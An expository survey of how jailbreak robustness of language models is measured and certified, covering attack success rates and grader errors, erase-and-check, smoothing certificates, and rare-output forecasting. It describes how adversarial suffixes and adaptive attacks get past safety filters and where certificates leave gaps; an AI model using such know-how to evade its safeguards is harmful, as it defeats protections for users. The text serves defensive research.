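A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests. In an attack called a jailbreak, an attacker rewords or extends such a request until the model complies. Adversarial risk can also describe this problem, but evaluators have to choose a new perturbation set and a new test of failure.

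### Adversarial risk for text

An attacker can replace, add or delete a token, but can't change it slightly, as they could change a pixel in an image by 8/255. The perturbation set is therefore a discrete set of texts, and gradients are a poor guide to which change will help the attack. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, which is too many to try.

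Researchers also haven't agreed on a radius for language models. For images, they keep the radius small so that the altered image still looks the same, because a picture of something else should get a different label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks, since a model should not produce harmful text for any input. Attackers may use role play, gibberish or very long prompts. But allowing every prompt isn't sensible either, because an attacker could paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. An evaluator has to pick some set, such as every prompt made by adding up to 20 tokens to a request, and the result applies only to that set.

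Free-form answers are also harder to score than labels, which are either right or wrong, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. A model may refuse the same prompt 99 times and answer harmfully once, so robustness depends on the distribution of responses, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

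Let P be a harmful request, S(P) the permitted versions of it, and s a perfect grader that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Then

adversarial risk = E[ max over P′ in S(P) of Pr( s(response to P′) = 1 ) ]

The average is over requests, and the probability is over the model's random choices. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines robustness as one minus the highest risk that any single attack in a stated family achieves. The definitions agree if an attack may treat each request differently, but they can differ if each attack adds one fixed suffix to every request. For example, if two suffixes each break a different half of the requests, each has a risk of 0.5, while the formula above gives 1.

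### When an attack success rate is a lower bound

An attack success rate is the share of requests on which a grader, usually another language model, classifies the attack as successful. Apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound on adversarial risk if the attack stays within S(P), the counted successes are real, and the attacker gets only as many tries as the definition allows.

Graders often break the second condition. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, and the grader recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate to expect:

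expected success rate = tα + f(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the measured rate is 0.14, nearly three times the true rate. The measured rate is too high whenever false successes outnumber missed ones. The overestimate is largest for robust models, because attacks on them produce mainly harmless responses, which the grader can mislabel as successes. Two models with the same true rate can also have different measured rates. In one example by Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 0.5 for both models and the grader is 80 percent accurate on both, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60.

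*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic graders with people. One grader had flagged 6,642 responses as harmful, and people agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22 percent. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Other graders did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. They would probably do better on ordinary output, since the sample leaves out the plain refusals that the first grader had marked as safe.

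Attacks that make many tries produce the most false successes. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 tries per request will almost certainly record a false success on each request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives. Having people confirm the flagged responses would restore the lower bound, as far as people agree on what is harmful.

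An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it gets, even with a perfect grader. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for one method and 31 percent for another. The first method could succeed with any of 392 responses per request, while the second had only one. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The two rates are therefore lower bounds on the risk from two different attackers.

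Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), found that designers had mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, and that most of the defences failed against attackers who could adapt.

### Erase-and-check

Some defences come with a proof. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, place a safety filter in front of the language model. The filter labels a text harmful or safe, but an attacker can fool it by adding a suffix. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows for suffixes of up to d tokens:

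1. Run the filter on the whole input. If it flags the input, reject it.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat until the filter flags a version or d tokens are gone.
4. Accept the input only if the filter passes every version.

Suppose the filter flags the request ABCD, and an attacker adds the suffix xyz. With d = 5, the procedure checks ABCDxyz, ABCDxy, ABCDx and then ABCD. The attacker may have chosen xyz so that the first three versions pass, but has no influence over the fourth, which is the original request. The filter flags it, so the procedure rejects the input. This works for every suffix of up to five tokens. In general, for any suffix of at most d tokens,

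Pr[ procedure rejects P + suffix ] ≥ Pr[ filter flags P ]

Certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so measuring it requires no attack. A filter made by prompting the language model Llama 2 caught 92 percent of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set, although a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate as low as about 97.5 percent. Without the erasing step, an attack needed only 12 added tokens to get every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter.

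The procedure calls the filter at most d + 1 times, or 21 times for d = 20. Harmless prompts need all 21 calls, because the procedure stops early only when it rejects a prompt.

The certified score doesn't depend on d, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100 percent. The drawback is that harmless prompts can be rejected too, since one flagged version is enough to reject a prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each of 21 versions independently with probability 1 percent, the procedure would reject 19 percent of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because versions of one prompt resemble each other, but cutting a sentence short can also make it look more harmful, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill". To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to pass short, incomplete requests and trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless ones.

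With d = 20, the false alarm rate was about 3 percent for Llama 2 and 2 percent for DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and the examples in the paper are requests for general knowledge, such as a description of Marie Curie's life. Harmless questions about drugs or computer security would probably cause more false alarms.

The number of filter calls rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The table gives the maximum number of calls for an input of 35 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20.

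| Where the added tokens may be | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 29 billion |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues erased at most six tokens, which took 28 seconds per prompt on short prompts. For suffix attacks, they also tried checking only a random 30 percent of the erased versions of the prompt. This caught more than 90 percent of the attacks they ran, but detection isn't guaranteed because the original request may be among the skipped versions.

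The certificate covers only added tokens. If an attacker paraphrases or translates a request, it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect the new version. For the suffix set, the result is an upper bound. With the Llama 2 filter, at most about 8 percent of these requests can get through, and the language model behind the filter may still refuse some of them.

### Smoothing over random edits

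Erase-and-check can reject an input on a single flag because attackers have little reason to make harmless requests look harmful. Randomized smoothing, which certifies image classifiers by a vote over noisy copies, needs a majority. Kumar and colleagues show that if erase-and-check also required a majority of the shortened versions to be flagged, it could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, or 10 instead of 20.

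Robey gives a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. The proof assumes that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of its suffix change, then derives the probability that the random edits change that many. If that probability is 80 percent for each copy, at least five of ten copies resist the attack with probability 99.4 percent.

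The calculation is correct, but nothing guarantees that an attacker's suffix is so fragile. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this assumption rarely holds, and attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters change, and estimates the decline from known attacks. With ε = 0.3, the guaranteed share of resistant copies in the example drops from 80 to 56 percent, and the 99.4 percent drops to 76. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but a new attack designed to survive random edits could still violate it.

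A proof can avoid assumptions about the attack by using only the model's behavior on randomly edited copies of the original prompt. Suppose each copy keeps 8 random tokens of a 40-token prompt and hides the rest, and the attacker replaces two tokens. Both are hidden in (32 × 31)/(40 × 39), or 64 percent, of the copies, so the attack can affect only the other 36 percent. If the model refuses 95 percent of copies of the original request, it still refuses at least 95 − 36 = 59 percent after the attack. With three replaced tokens, the bound falls to 45 percent and no longer guarantees that the model refuses most copies.

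Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, build on this kind of random hiding. They keep the fixed parts of a prompt intact, hide tokens in the changeable part, and train the model to handle the gaps. The success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent, though the lower figure comes from running attacks and is not certified. The certificate covers a limited number of changed tokens. Long suffixes are difficult for any such method because, even if each copy showed only one token, replacing 20 of 40 tokens would affect half of the copies.

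Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, extend the idea to any kind of random edit. As in the proof for Gaussian noise, they look for the worst model consistent with the observed votes. Finding it is a knapsack problem, the task of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items, and a simple greedy method solves it. In their application, the model counts as failing if it outputs "sure", so the guarantee doesn't cover a harmful answer that begins some other way.

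| Certificate | Changes covered | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Up to d added tokens | The filter flags the original request |
| SmoothLLM | An added suffix | Every attack fails once k characters change |
| SmoothLLM, revised in 2025 | An added suffix | New attacks are as fragile as known ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Any text within a stated distance | Behaviour on edited copies of the original |
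| Cheng and colleagues | A limited number of changed tokens | Behaviour on partly hidden copies of the original |

Two other papers extend certification. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses conversations with several turns, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a smoothing defence that also works with closed models.

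### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A different approach replaces the maximum in adversarial risk with a probability. It estimates how often inputs from a stated distribution cause a failure, rather than whether any input does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study failures too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and eight artificial input distributions in which each token is independent of the others, such as random Spanish tokens. A run counted as a failure if the model chose a particular next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true failure probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method then had only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even one failure by random sampling.

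Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger, and the new distribution includes it in one input in ten. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000. In 1,000 draws there are about 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton use gradients to find a suitable distribution, either by adjusting each token's probability separately or by a random walk that changes one token at a time. The estimate is correct on average if the new distribution can produce every failure, but the search may never find a trigger, and then the estimate is zero.

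Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. It records the network's activations just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real records give 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The estimate is too high if large values of both parts occur together less often than independence implies, and too low if they occur together more often.

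Wu and Hilton report average squared errors in the natural logarithm of the probability. The table converts these into the factor by which an estimate was typically off.

| Method | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.3 |

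These factors are probably too favourable, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling then often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities.

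Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six stages' probabilities, each one in ten. The method was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Activation extrapolation scored better when the evaluation penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

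Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, but it can't work where finding a failure is infeasible. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code and is designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code. The probability of any given code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

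Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study what will happen when a full-size model receives far more queries than its developer tested. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

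Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. They assume that it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for one in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a trend for many distributions, but the test sample may be too small for the trend to hold.

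Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is about 63 percent.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. A smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked them for a key word had an average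 error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who start asking about new topics. Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and reweighting the results.

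### Why these estimates are not bounds

An exact failure probability would be a lower bound on adversarial risk over the same inputs, because an average can't exceed a maximum. Estimates of that probability are not lower bounds, because they can be too high. Activation extrapolation can give a positive probability for a token that the model never produces, and about two thirds of Jones and colleagues' main forecasts were not underestimates. A real failure found by importance sampling is still a witness, just as if an attack had found it, but the probability calculated from it is not a bound.

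A low failure probability does not limit what an attacker can do. If one in 10^30 of the 10^94 possible suffixes made a model comply, random sampling would never find one, yet 10^64 of them would work. A model that fails on one ordinary request in a billion would fail about once a day when handling a billion requests a day, but an attacker who found the failing request could send it repeatedly.
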